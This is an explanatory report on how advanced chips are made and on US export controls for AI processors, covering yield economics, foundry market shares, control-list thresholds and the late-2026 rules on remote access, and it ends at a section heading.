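# Semiconductor export controls and the chip strategies of Europe and Asia

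## How chips are made, and why so few factories make the most advanced ones

A chip is a piece of silicon, often no bigger than a fingernail, that carries an electronic circuit. The largest chips hold about a hundred billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up processors and memory. Cars, phones, power grids, weapons and data centres all run on chips. A handful of countries hold the machines, materials and skills needed to make the most advanced ones, and since 2022 governments have increasingly used this to put pressure on other countries. The United States restricts exports of AI processors, and of the tools for making them, to China. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make key machines, have added their own restrictions, and China limits exports of materials such as gallium. Governments in Europe, Asia and North America also pay companies to build factories at home. How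 much these policies can achieve depends on who performs each step of production and how hard it would be for others to learn it.

Chip sales have grown very quickly. They came to $796 billion worldwide in 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). On 1 December 2026, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), the industry's statistical body, raised its forecast to $1.8 trillion for 2026 and about $2.6 trillion for 2027. EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026) attributes the revision mainly to memory chips, which store data. WSTS expects memory sales to grow by 345% in 2026 and pass $1 trillion because AI data centres need so much memory. Logic chips, which process data and include AI processors, should bring in about $465 billion, according to the WSTS figures in 凤凰网's *WSTS预测* (2026). In August,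 the market research company Gartner (2026) forecast a somewhat smaller total for all chips and put AI data centres at 36.5% of chip revenue.

Memory is scarce and expensive, so much of that growth comes from higher prices. This makes market shares in 2026 easy to misread. A company with flat sales from 2025 to 2026 would lose more than half of its share of the world market without closing any production lines.

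### One processor, from design to test

Nvidia, the American company that sells most of the world's AI processors, is fabless, meaning that it designs chips and pays other companies to make them. Its Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, is a useful example because its two main pieces of silicon are each about as large as a factory can print.

Work on such a chip starts years before it goes on sale. Engineers write code that specifies what the circuit has to do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then turns the code into a network of logic gates, places the gates, draws the wires between them and checks whether signals will arrive on time. No team could lay out a hundred billion transistors by hand. Designers also save work by licensing finished circuit blocks, such as processor cores from the British company Arm or the circuits that connect a chip to its memory. The manufacturer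 supplies a process design kit, a set of files with the rules a layout must obey and models of how its factory's transistors behave. A layout that follows one manufacturer's kit will not work in another's factory, so moving it means redoing much of the physical design and its checks.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. It makes Blackwell on its N4 process, a refinement of its 5 nm generation. Blackwell accounted for much of the demand for N4 in late 2025, according to Counterpoint Research.

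Production begins with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, on which the factory builds many copies of the circuit layer by layer. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film of insulator, semiconductor or metal, and another coats it with a light-sensitive material called resist. A lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto the resist, and a developer washes away the parts the light has changed. Etching then removes the film where the resist is gone. Between these steps, other tools implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat and check for faults. The lowest layers form the transistors, and a dozen or more layers of metal above connect them. A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months, and a stray particle at any step can ruin a chip.

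Lithography determines how fine the pattern can be. The older of the two most advanced methods, immersion DUV, uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a film of water between lens and wafer that sharpens the image. The newer, EUV, uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines. A factory without EUV can still print very fine lines by exposing one layer several times with shifted patterns, but every extra pass costs money and raises the risk of defects. With either method, one exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or about 8.6 square centimetres, and each of Blackwell's two large pieces nearly fills that area.

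Manufacturing generations, or nodes, have names such as "5 nm" that once would have referred to the size of some part of the transistor but no longer do. At the 5 nm node, the distance from one transistor gate to the next is around fifty nanometres. The number is now a model name for a process that packs in more transistors, or uses less power, than the one before. Two companies' "2 nm" processes can differ in both transistor density and power use. In common usage, the leading edge in 2026 means 5 nm and below, while mature or legacy nodes are those of 28 nm and above, which are still used to make most of the chips in a car. TSMC counts everything from 7 nm down as "advanced".

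After the wafer leaves the factory floor, a tester touches fine probes to each die (a single chip before packaging) and marks those that fail. A saw then separates the dies. An ordinary chip only needs to be mounted in a protective case with electrical contacts and tested again, which many chip companies leave to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company. AI processors need more advanced packaging. For Blackwell, TSMC uses a method it calls CoWoS, placing the two dies side by side and surrounding them with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit millimetres from the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it running. For much of the AI boom, CoWoS capacity has been as scarce as the dies themselves.

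Fabless companies and foundries developed together. Until TSMC opened in 1987, a company that wanted to sell chips usually had to own a factory, and many still do. Intel of the United States, Infineon of Germany and Texas Instruments are integrated manufacturers, which design chips and make them in their own plants. Some companies mix the two models. Samsung of South Korea makes memory and processors for its own phones and also runs a foundry for others, Intel has been trying to add a foundry business, and Infineon buys wafers from foundries for some of its products. The foundry model prevailed for the most advanced chips because a factory that serves dozens of designers can stay full when any one of them has a bad year.

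The table below gives the home countries of the companies that lead each step. The foundry percentages are calculated from the second-quarter revenues of the ten largest foundries, added up by headquarters country, in TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). For the other steps, the number of suppliers better shows how much choice a buyer has.

| Step | Who leads, by headquarters | Share or number of suppliers |
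|---|---|---|
| Design software (EDA) | United States (Synopsys, Cadence); Germany through Siemens EDA, which is based in the United States | Three companies hold most of the market |
| Licensed circuit blocks | United Kingdom (Arm); United States (Synopsys, Cadence) | Arm leads in processor cores |
| Design of AI processors | United States (Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom) | Nvidia sells the most |
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML) | 100% |
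| Etching and deposition machines | United States (Applied Materials, Lam Research); Japan (Tokyo Electron) | Three companies lead |
| Foundry production, all nodes | Taiwan; China; South Korea; United States | About 78%; 8.5%; 6%; 3% of revenue |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung); United States (Micron) | Three companies make nearly all of it |
| Packaging and test | Taiwan (ASE, TSMC); United States (Amkor); China (JCET) | ASE is the largest OSAT |

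No country leads in every category, and an AI processor depends on nearly all of them, so a government that controls only one can still stop a product. No European Union company is among the ten largest foundries.

### What a market share measures

TrendForce gives TSMC 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung follows with 5.9%, then SMIC, China's largest foundry, with 5.4%, UMC of Taiwan with 3.9% and the American company GlobalFoundries with 3.2%. Counterpoint estimates TSMC's share at 73%. It put Samsung's at 7% in the first quarter, including the foundry's work for Samsung's own chip-design arm. IDC (2026), another research company, expected TSMC to take 44% in the year as a whole, but of a much wider market that it calls Foundry 2.0, which also includes packaging and testing, lithography masks, and the in-house production of integrated manufacturers outside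 memory. The narrow figure is the better guide to how dependent Nvidia is on TSMC, but even that one is too low, because it mixes the newest chips with display drivers and power controllers made on twenty-year-old processes.

In the second quarter, TSMC earned 3% of its wafer revenue at 2 nm, 30% at 3 nm and 33% at 5 nm, according to StorageNewsletter's *TSMC*. Applying that combined share of about two-thirds to the $40.2 billion that TrendForce records for the quarter gives about $26 billion from the leading edge, meaning 5 nm and below. The true figure is a little lower, since wafer revenue excludes packaging and some other services. Samsung's whole foundry business took in $3.26 billion. Even if all of that had come from the leading edge, which it did not, TSMC would still have had close to nine-tenths of the leading-edge work that the two companies did for customers. SMIC sells very little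 at that level, and Intel's leading-edge output goes almost entirely into its own products.

TSMC's revenue is also shifting towards its most advanced processes. Those at 5 nm and below brought in 69% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 60% a year earlier. The 69% consisted of 8% from 2 nm, 33% from 3 nm and 28% from 5 nm, according to the Taiwanese reporter 黃 (2026) in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, a report on the company's results.

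Revenue is a poor measure of capacity, which the industry counts in wafers per month. Suppose two factories each process 50,000 wafers a month, but one sells 3 nm wafers for $18,000 each and the other sells 28 nm wafers for $3,000 each. They have equal capacity, but the first earns 86% of their combined revenue. China's foundries sell mostly older nodes, so they hold a larger share of the world's wafer capacity than their 8.5% of foundry revenue suggests, and capacity matters more than revenue when a carmaker runs short of simple chips.

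Where companies have their headquarters is a third matter, and official documents are careless about it. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a proposal for a new chip law, puts the EU at less than 10% of global semiconductor production. A footnote explains that this is a share of revenue across the whole value chain, from design software and machines to packaging, and that it includes only companies with headquarters in the EU. By this method, the chips that GlobalFoundries makes in Dresden count as American, and those that Infineon makes in Malaysia count as European. ASML's lithography machines also count towards the EU's share, although they are not chips. European Parliament Research repeats the number as a share of production, without the footnote. The figure is a fair measure of how European companies are doing, but it cannot show how many chips factories in Europe would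 still make if shipping from Asia stopped. The EU's production target for 2030 has the same ambiguity.

The Commission also writes that the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nm. This claim is stronger because it hardly depends on the choice of measure.

### Who can make leading-edge chips in late 2026

Five companies come up in any discussion of the leading edge, and they stand at very different points.

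TSMC makes 2 nm chips in volume and is raising output fast. Their share of its wafer revenue rose from 3% in the second quarter to 8% in the third. Its next node, A14, should enter trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's account of the company's October earnings call. TSMC is building most of its new capacity in Taiwan, where it plans thirteen more plants for advanced chips and advanced packaging over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad. Its second Arizona factory, which will make 3 nm chips, should start production in the third quarter of 2027.

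Samsung and Intel brought 2 nm chips to market before TSMC. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), both had products on sale in the first quarter of 2026, Samsung with its Exynos 2600 phone processor and Intel with its Panther Lake laptop processor. Revenue so far does not support TechInsights' view that this challenges TSMC's dominance. TSMC's 2 nm sales were roughly $3.5 billion in the third quarter, only its second with any, which is about as much as Samsung's foundry business earned from all its nodes in the second quarter. Samsung's problem is yield, the proportion of its chips that work. In mid-2026, half a year after the first products shipped, Counterpoint still described better 2 nm yield as the foundry's major target. Intel's yield is harder to judge from outside, because a company that makes chips for itself can sell products despite a poor yield and absorb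 the cost in its own accounts.

Rapidus, which Japanese firms and the Japanese government set up in 2022, does not produce chips commercially. It made its first 2 nm test transistors in July 2025 at a new plant in Hokkaido and aims for volume production in 2027.

SMIC cannot buy EUV machines because the Netherlands does not license their export to China. It makes 7 nm-class chips with immersion DUV and repeated exposure, and has made some progress towards 5 nm with the same method. Its revenue still rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026, which TrendForce attributes to orders for PCs and notebooks, demand for the supporting chips used around AI processors, and memory shortages. Hardly any of that growth depends on the most advanced manufacturing processes. SMIC's 5.4% share of the foundry market is close to Samsung's 5.9%, although the two companies are quite different.

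### The price of staying in

A leading-edge factory costs $20 billion or more. Most of that goes on machines that lose their value within a few years even if they sit idle, so a half-empty plant costs nearly as much as a full one. Developing the process costs billions more before the first sale. TSMC plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to 张. At its second-quarter pace, Samsung's foundry would take in about $13 billion in a year, so TSMC plans to spend nearly five times its closest rival's annual sales.

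TSMC can pay for this out of its own profits. In the third quarter it had revenue of $46.7 billion and an operating margin of 58.7%, or about $27 billion of operating profit. At that rate, a little over two quarters cover the year's investment. Once a 7 nm plant has paid off its machines, it can keep making wafers at low cost, and the profit goes into the next node. Even for TSMC, a new process lowers margins at first. Its gross margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4% between the second and third quarters, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes to larger shipments of 2 nm chips. A newcomer making only the new node would have no older plants to help fund it or offset its lower early margins.

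TSMC's advantage most likely comes from yield. Money alone does not explain the gap, since Samsung and Intel have both spent heavily for decades and can both buy EUV machines. Newer equipment does not explain it either, since TSMC intends to wait until 2030 to adopt High-NA EUV, ASML's latest and sharpest kind of lithography. When an analyst on the October call suggested that this put TSMC behind competitors, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, answered that by then the technology would be mature and its cost right for volume production.

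### Yield and learning

Yield is the fraction of dies on a wafer that work. The simplest model of it needs two quantities: the area of the die, A, in square centimetres, and the density of fatal defects, D, in defects per square centimetre. A die then has A × D defects on average. If defects fall at random and independently, like raindrops on paving stones, the number on any one die follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability that a die has none is

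Y = exp(−A × D)

A process in good order might have a D of 0.1. The yield for a die of 1 cm², roughly the size of a phone processor, is then exp(−0.1), or about 90%. For a die of 8 cm², the size of one of Blackwell's halves, it falls to exp(−0.8), or about 45%. A 30-centimetre wafer has room for about 65 whole dies of 8 cm², so at that yield a factory can sell about 29 of them.

| Defects per cm² | Yield, 1 cm² die | Yield, 8 cm² die | Good 8 cm² dies per wafer |
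|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 13 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 44 |

Halving the defect density D from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the small die's yield only from 90% to 95%. For the large die, it raises output from 29 good chips per wafer to 44, about 50% more, with the same machines and electricity. If a wafer costs $20,000 to process, the cost of each good large die drops from about $690 to $455. At the defect density in the top row of the table, where a new process might start, the phone chip could already be commercially viable, but the AI processor would not be. Consistent with the formula, the first 2 nm products from Samsung and Intel were for phones and laptops, and TSMC's first 2 nm revenue came in the quarter when stocks of new iPhones were building up.

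The formula underestimates the yield of large dies because real defects tend to cluster, and ten defects on one die spoil only that die. A common correction for clustering, with a typical setting, raises the 45% yield to about 51%. Designers also build in spare parts. A graphics processor consists of many identical blocks, so the maker can switch off a faulty one and sell the chip as a slightly slower model. A designer can also split one large circuit into several small dies and join them in the package, which is one reason packaging has become so important. All of these reduce the losses from a high D, but they help every manufacturer, so the one with the lower D still has an advantage.

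Engineers lower D mostly by tracing defects to their causes. Inspection tools scan wafers between steps, and the final electrical test produces a map of which dies failed and where. If failures cluster near the edge of the wafer, or appear only on wafers that passed through one etching chamber, the pattern suggests a likely cause. Engineers then change a temperature, a gas flow or a cleaning routine, run more wafers and check the results. Certain shapes in a layout print badly even without contamination, and the factory finds out only when a customer sends in a design that contains them. What a factory learns therefore depends on how many wafers it runs and how varied the designs are.

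A new entrant learns more slowly because it processes fewer wafers. IDC reports that TSMC has raised its target for 3 nm capacity to 165,000 wafers a month. A newcomer running 5,000 a month would need 33 months to process as many as TSMC would in one, and by then TSMC will have moved on to the next node. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the newcomer's disadvantage, because engineers learn less from the ten-thousandth wafer than from the hundredth, and because a newcomer can hire experienced engineers or license a process, as Rapidus did from IBM. Rapidus also plans to process wafers one at a time at steps where other factories process them in batches, so that it gets data from each wafer sooner. That could speed up learning per wafer, but only volume production will show whether it can make up for having fewer wafers.

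### Customers who choose years ahead

To make more wafers, a manufacturer needs customers, who must choose a process before they can know its yield. A designer who wants a processor on sale in 2028 must choose a process design kit in 2026, and the choice is expensive to reverse. It is therefore sensible to choose the manufacturer whose last node worked. Wei said in October that more customers were taking part in the development of A14 than had done so for the 2 nm process at the same stage. Besides promising revenue, those customers provide early designs that reveal which layouts print badly, and forecasts that let TSMC order machines with some confidence that it will fill them. Their orders also increase the number of wafers TSMC makes, which lowers D and attracts more orders.

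The present shortage has not broken this circle. TrendForce found TSMC's 5 nm-class and 3 nm lines fully booked in the second quarter, and IDC reports that TSMC has raised wafer prices by more than 5%, so customers have good reason to try other foundries. Some have turned to Samsung's foundry, which raised its own prices and won new orders, including some for the base dies that sit under stacks of HBM. Its market share fell anyway. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's research site, put it at 7.1% in the last quarter of 2025, when Samsung was already shipping 2 nm products, and two quarters later it was 5.9%. The foundry's revenue slipped slightly over the same half-year while the market grew. Samsung lost ground despite decades of experience, a working 2 nm process and a rival that cannot meet demand, so a newcomer should not count on the shortage to bring it customers.

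The yield formula shows how large a discount such a newcomer would have to offer. If its process has 0.2 defects per square centimetre and TSMC's has 0.1, a buyer of 8 cm² dies gets 13 good ones from the newcomer's wafer and 29 from TSMC's. The newcomer must then sell its wafers for less than half of TSMC's price to match TSMC's price per good die, although its own costs per wafer are probably higher. For a 1 cm² die, a discount of about 10% is enough. An entrant at the leading edge therefore does best to begin with small chips, and the large AI processors that governments most want to make at home are the last product it could sell profitably.

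## How American rules decide which chips may be exported

American companies supply most chip design software and many of the machines in every advanced factory. The United States uses this position to control even chips that no American company makes or sells. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, which are part of the Export Administration Regulations. A seller has to work out whether American law covers the item, whether it is on the control list, who will receive it and, if the sale needs a licence, how officials are likely to judge the application.

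Suppose a dealer in Singapore wants to sell 1,000 Nvidia H100s to a Malaysian company's data centre near Kuala Lumpur. The H100 is the AI processor that came before Blackwell, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. Since November 2026, such a sale has required a licence from the US government, even if the chips never enter the United States. The regulations call a shipment from one foreign country to another a reexport and treat it much like an export from the United States.

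### When American law covers a foreign product

The regulations cover anything in the United States or shipped from it, and anything of US origin wherever it is. Two further tests extend them to goods made abroad.

The de minimis test determines whether American law covers a foreign product that contains American parts. The seller adds up the value of the US-origin content that would need a licence if it were sent to the same destination by itself, then divides by the value of the whole product. For most destinations, including China, American law covers the product if the share is above 25%. For a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10%. A German instrument worth €200,000 with €40,000 of such content has a share of 20%, so under this test American law would cover it if it were going to Iran but not if it were going to China. Some goods have no minimum.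 The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Updates on Semiconductor Controls* gives the example of certain chipmaking machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, which are covered if they contain a single US-origin chip.

The foreign direct product rule covers an advanced processor if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory in which a major piece of equipment is itself the direct product of such technology. For example, a company in Shanghai might design a processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan. American law covers that chip even if none of its parts come from the United States, because TSMC's production lines include etching and deposition machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research. Every leading foundry buys such machines, so a designer cannot escape the rule by switching to another one.

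The rule covers advanced processors bound for any country, and the government kept that scope when it rewrote other provisions in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Not every export the rule covers needs a licence. A company in Paris can buy H100s without one, but American law still applies to the chips after they arrive, and the company would need a licence to resell them to China.

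### How the control list measures a chip

The control list gives each kind of sensitive item a code. Advanced processors come under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Whether a processor comes under 3A090 depends mainly on two numbers.

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

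TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The regulations define total processing performance (TPP) as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. A MacTOPS is a trillion "multiply-accumulate" steps per second, each a multiplication followed by an addition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the formula includes the 2 because chip makers count each step as two operations on their data sheets. The seller calculates TPP for each number format the chip supports and takes the highest. Many chips do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so both formats often give the same TPP.

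The data-centre version of the H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. TPP excludes the doubled speed that data sheets also advertise, which the chip reaches only by skipping zeros in the data.

Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with the three-dimensional transistors used since roughly the 16 nm node. NVIDIA (2022) puts the H100's die at 814 mm², so its performance density is 15,832 / 814, or about 19.4. A chip is on the list if it meets the conditions in any row of this table.

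| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100's score is more than three times the first threshold. For chips in the lower band, 3A090.b, sellers can sometimes notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a licence. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as those on gaming graphics cards, are controlled only at 4,800 TPP and above.

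Density matters because buyers can connect many processors. If the rules limited only TPP, Nvidia could cut the H100's design down to a 200 mm² chip with a TPP of about 3,900 and sell four in place of each H100. The density limit keeps this smaller chip on the list because its density would still be 19.4. To stay off the list with a TPP just under 2,400, a chip needs at least 750 mm² of silicon, about six times as much as the H100 uses for the same performance. Designers can still make such a chip, but buyers have to pay for a lot of wafer area that adds very little performance.

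Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. The chip has the same die size as the H100, but its total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 and performance density of 2.9 are just under the rule's limits.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.0 | about 2,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | about 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
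| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 22 | about 8,000 |

The H20 is relatively slow at arithmetic, which matters most for training AI models. A trained model generating text must repeatedly read its parameters from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, but neither TPP nor performance density measures it.

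### Who receives the chip

Whether a listed chip needs an export licence depends on its destination. Exporters need one for countries in Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China, Russia and Iran, and for countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, which raise concerns about national security or missile technology. Countries in these groups are exempt if they also belong to certain groups of US partners. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes as having a higher than normal risk of diversion to other destinations. Exports to EU member states do not need a licence on the basis of destination.

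This is why the dealer in Singapore now needs a licence. If the data centre belonged to an American company such as Microsoft, the sale would be exempt as long as the seller met certain reporting requirements.

Listed chips need a licence anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another D:5 country. A Chinese cloud company therefore cannot avoid the controls by opening a subsidiary in Frankfurt.

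BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. The requirement sometimes covers goods that other buyers can get without one. A listing used to apply only to the named organisation, so its legally separate subsidiaries could usually keep buying. The Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together own at least 50%. A supplier owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would face the same restrictions as its owners. The rule covered Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips whose Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the list since December 2024.

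The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025, after a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason for the two-month extension. European exporters still have to know who owns their customers in case the rule returns in January.

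### How officials judge an application

BIS decides on licences together with other departments, and the regulations set out how strictly officials will review an application. Under a presumption of denial, an applicant should expect a refusal. Under case-by-case review the outcome is open, and under a presumption of approval officials need a reason to refuse. From 2023 until January 2026, a presumption of denial applied to exports of the most capable chips to China.

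A rule in the Federal Register (2026), effective on 15 January, moved some of them to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The H200, which has the H100's processor and faster memory, qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X. Blackwell exceeds both limits. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and the applicant must show that:

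- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders, and foundries will not divert capacity from them;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its users and keep out unauthorised ones, including those who connect remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has checked the chips' performance before they leave.

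The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore be shipped to the United States first. A Chinese company that wants H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, and has a better chance of getting them delivered to Shanghai. That is hard to reconcile with the worry about diversion, since American officials can inspect a site in Malaysia far more easily than one in China.

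### How the rules grew

The table lists the main changes since October 2022. Several responded to ways sellers or buyers had adapted to the previous rules.

| Date | Change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for AI chips going to China that combine high performance with fast connections to other chips; controls on chipmaking tools | Slow China's military use of AI and supercomputers |
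| October 2023 | Performance density replaces the connection test; more countries need licences; controls follow Chinese-owned buyers abroad | Catch redesigned chips and purchases through third countries |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and 24 more types of tool | Make it harder for China to produce advanced chips |
| January 2025 | Checks by foundries and packaging firms; AI Diffusion Rule | Detect disguised orders; manage the spread of AI computing worldwide |
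| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, by letter to Nvidia | Cover chips with fast memory or connections |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule, suspended since November 2025 | Stop listed firms from buying through subsidiaries |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Allow some sales of older chips while protecting American supply |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese firms, and for five more countries | Stop Chinese firms from renting what they cannot buy |

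The first version controlled chips that scored at least 4,800 on the TPP scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks the company was offering China the A800, which had the same arithmetic performance but a connection speed of 400 GB/s. The 2023 rule removed the connection test, which ended sales of the A800 and led to the H20. In April 2025 the government stopped the H20 by letter, without publishing a new formula for designers to work around. A few months later it let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue.

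The December 2024 rule partly concerns chipmaking machines, but its memory controls also affect processors. An AI chip without HBM is of little use, so limiting separately sold memory restricts how many processors China can finish, even if it can make the dies. Bureau of Industry and Security officials said the new direct product rules were meant to impair the ability to produce advanced chips. The following month, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how foundries and packaging firms should check who they are working for.

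### The AI Diffusion Rule and the divided EU

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarises the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

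The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen partners could buy almost without limit, while China and other embargoed countries could buy almost nothing. Every other country had a quota of about 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre operators. Ten EU members, including Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands, were in the top tier, and the other seventeen, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, were in the middle tier. A company planning a large computing centre would have had good reason to choose Germany over Poland, although both are in the EU single market and Poland is a NATO ally of the United States. The European Commission objected the day the rule was announced, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

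Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and from American partners, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster notes that the delay left companies unsure which provisions still applied. The American rules again treat all EU members equally, but that can change quickly, because a quota of this kind needs neither a vote in Congress nor the consent of the countries affected.

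### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could rent them. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). An engineer in Beijing could therefore run computing jobs on chips that stayed in Malaysia or Japan.

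Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that listed chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in China or another D:5 country. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, or some 330 Blackwell processors. The rule applies worldwide, so a seller may need a licence to supply a data centre in Finland or Spain because of the data centre's customers, even though exports to those countries don't otherwise require one.

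The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million processor-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. A cluster of 760 H100s running continuously would take about five months to do the same work. The threshold therefore allows research, running models and even training a model like V3 slowly, but it is far too low for training at the scale of the leading laboratories in 2026.

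Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between two buildings, because the rule counts "linked" data centres together if they share resources and work as one. Unlinked sites appear to count separately, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers, though it would struggle to train a single large model on them.

The requirement also covers later changes of use. If a data centre bought its chips to serve a local bank and then starts renting them to a Chinese AI company above the threshold, the owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Officials will review applications case by case. Morrison Foerster call some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rental deals contestable, understandably,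 since operators had relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014.

The rules exempt commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to select products and posts. Bureau of Industry and Security officials consider these less of a threat. The exemption will be hard to police, because the same processors can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, and data centre operators do not always know what their customers are computing.

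Enforcement depends largely on data centres wanting more chips in the future. An operator in Southeast Asia may be beyond the reach of an American court, but it still needs Nvidia's next generation of chips. BIS also threatens import restrictions and stricter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

### What the controls cost American suppliers

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the best-known measurement of what happened to American companies when the government placed their Chinese customers under export controls. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would explain, an average loss of $857 million per company and $130 billion in total. Bank lending to these suppliers, their profits and their employment also declined.

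The $130 billion is a change in market value, so it reflects the losses investors expected over many years, not an annual cost. The study mainly covers restrictions on named customers and does not isolate the effect of the performance thresholds. Its most useful finding for judging the policy is that American suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers in general, including those they could still legally sell to. The study found no sign that they replaced these customers with customers or suppliers at home or in friendly countries.

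Nvidia's accounts give a direct figure for what the export thresholds cost it. In the quarter to April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of the chips. The H20 was made for the Chinese market and had few other buyers. A ban on the H200 costs Nvidia less than its lost Chinese sales would suggest, because TSMC's advanced lines are full and Nvidia can use the wafers for chips it sells elsewhere. The ban will cost Nvidia more if the shortage of manufacturing capacity ends.

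Paperwork adds a burden that is hard to measure. In comments on the 2022 rule, one company or trade group told BIS that the controls affected tens of millions of separate components and other items, each of which needed analysis, marking or other handling. Another warned that smaller firms would stop legal exports out of caution, which fits what the New York Fed researchers found. Official estimates of the burden are low. BIS expected the January 2026 policy to add 100 applications a year, requiring a total of 28.3 hours of work. That is 17 minutes per application, which is hardly enough to gather the evidence on American supply, foundry capacity and remote users that the rule requires.

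### The security case and the problem of substitutes

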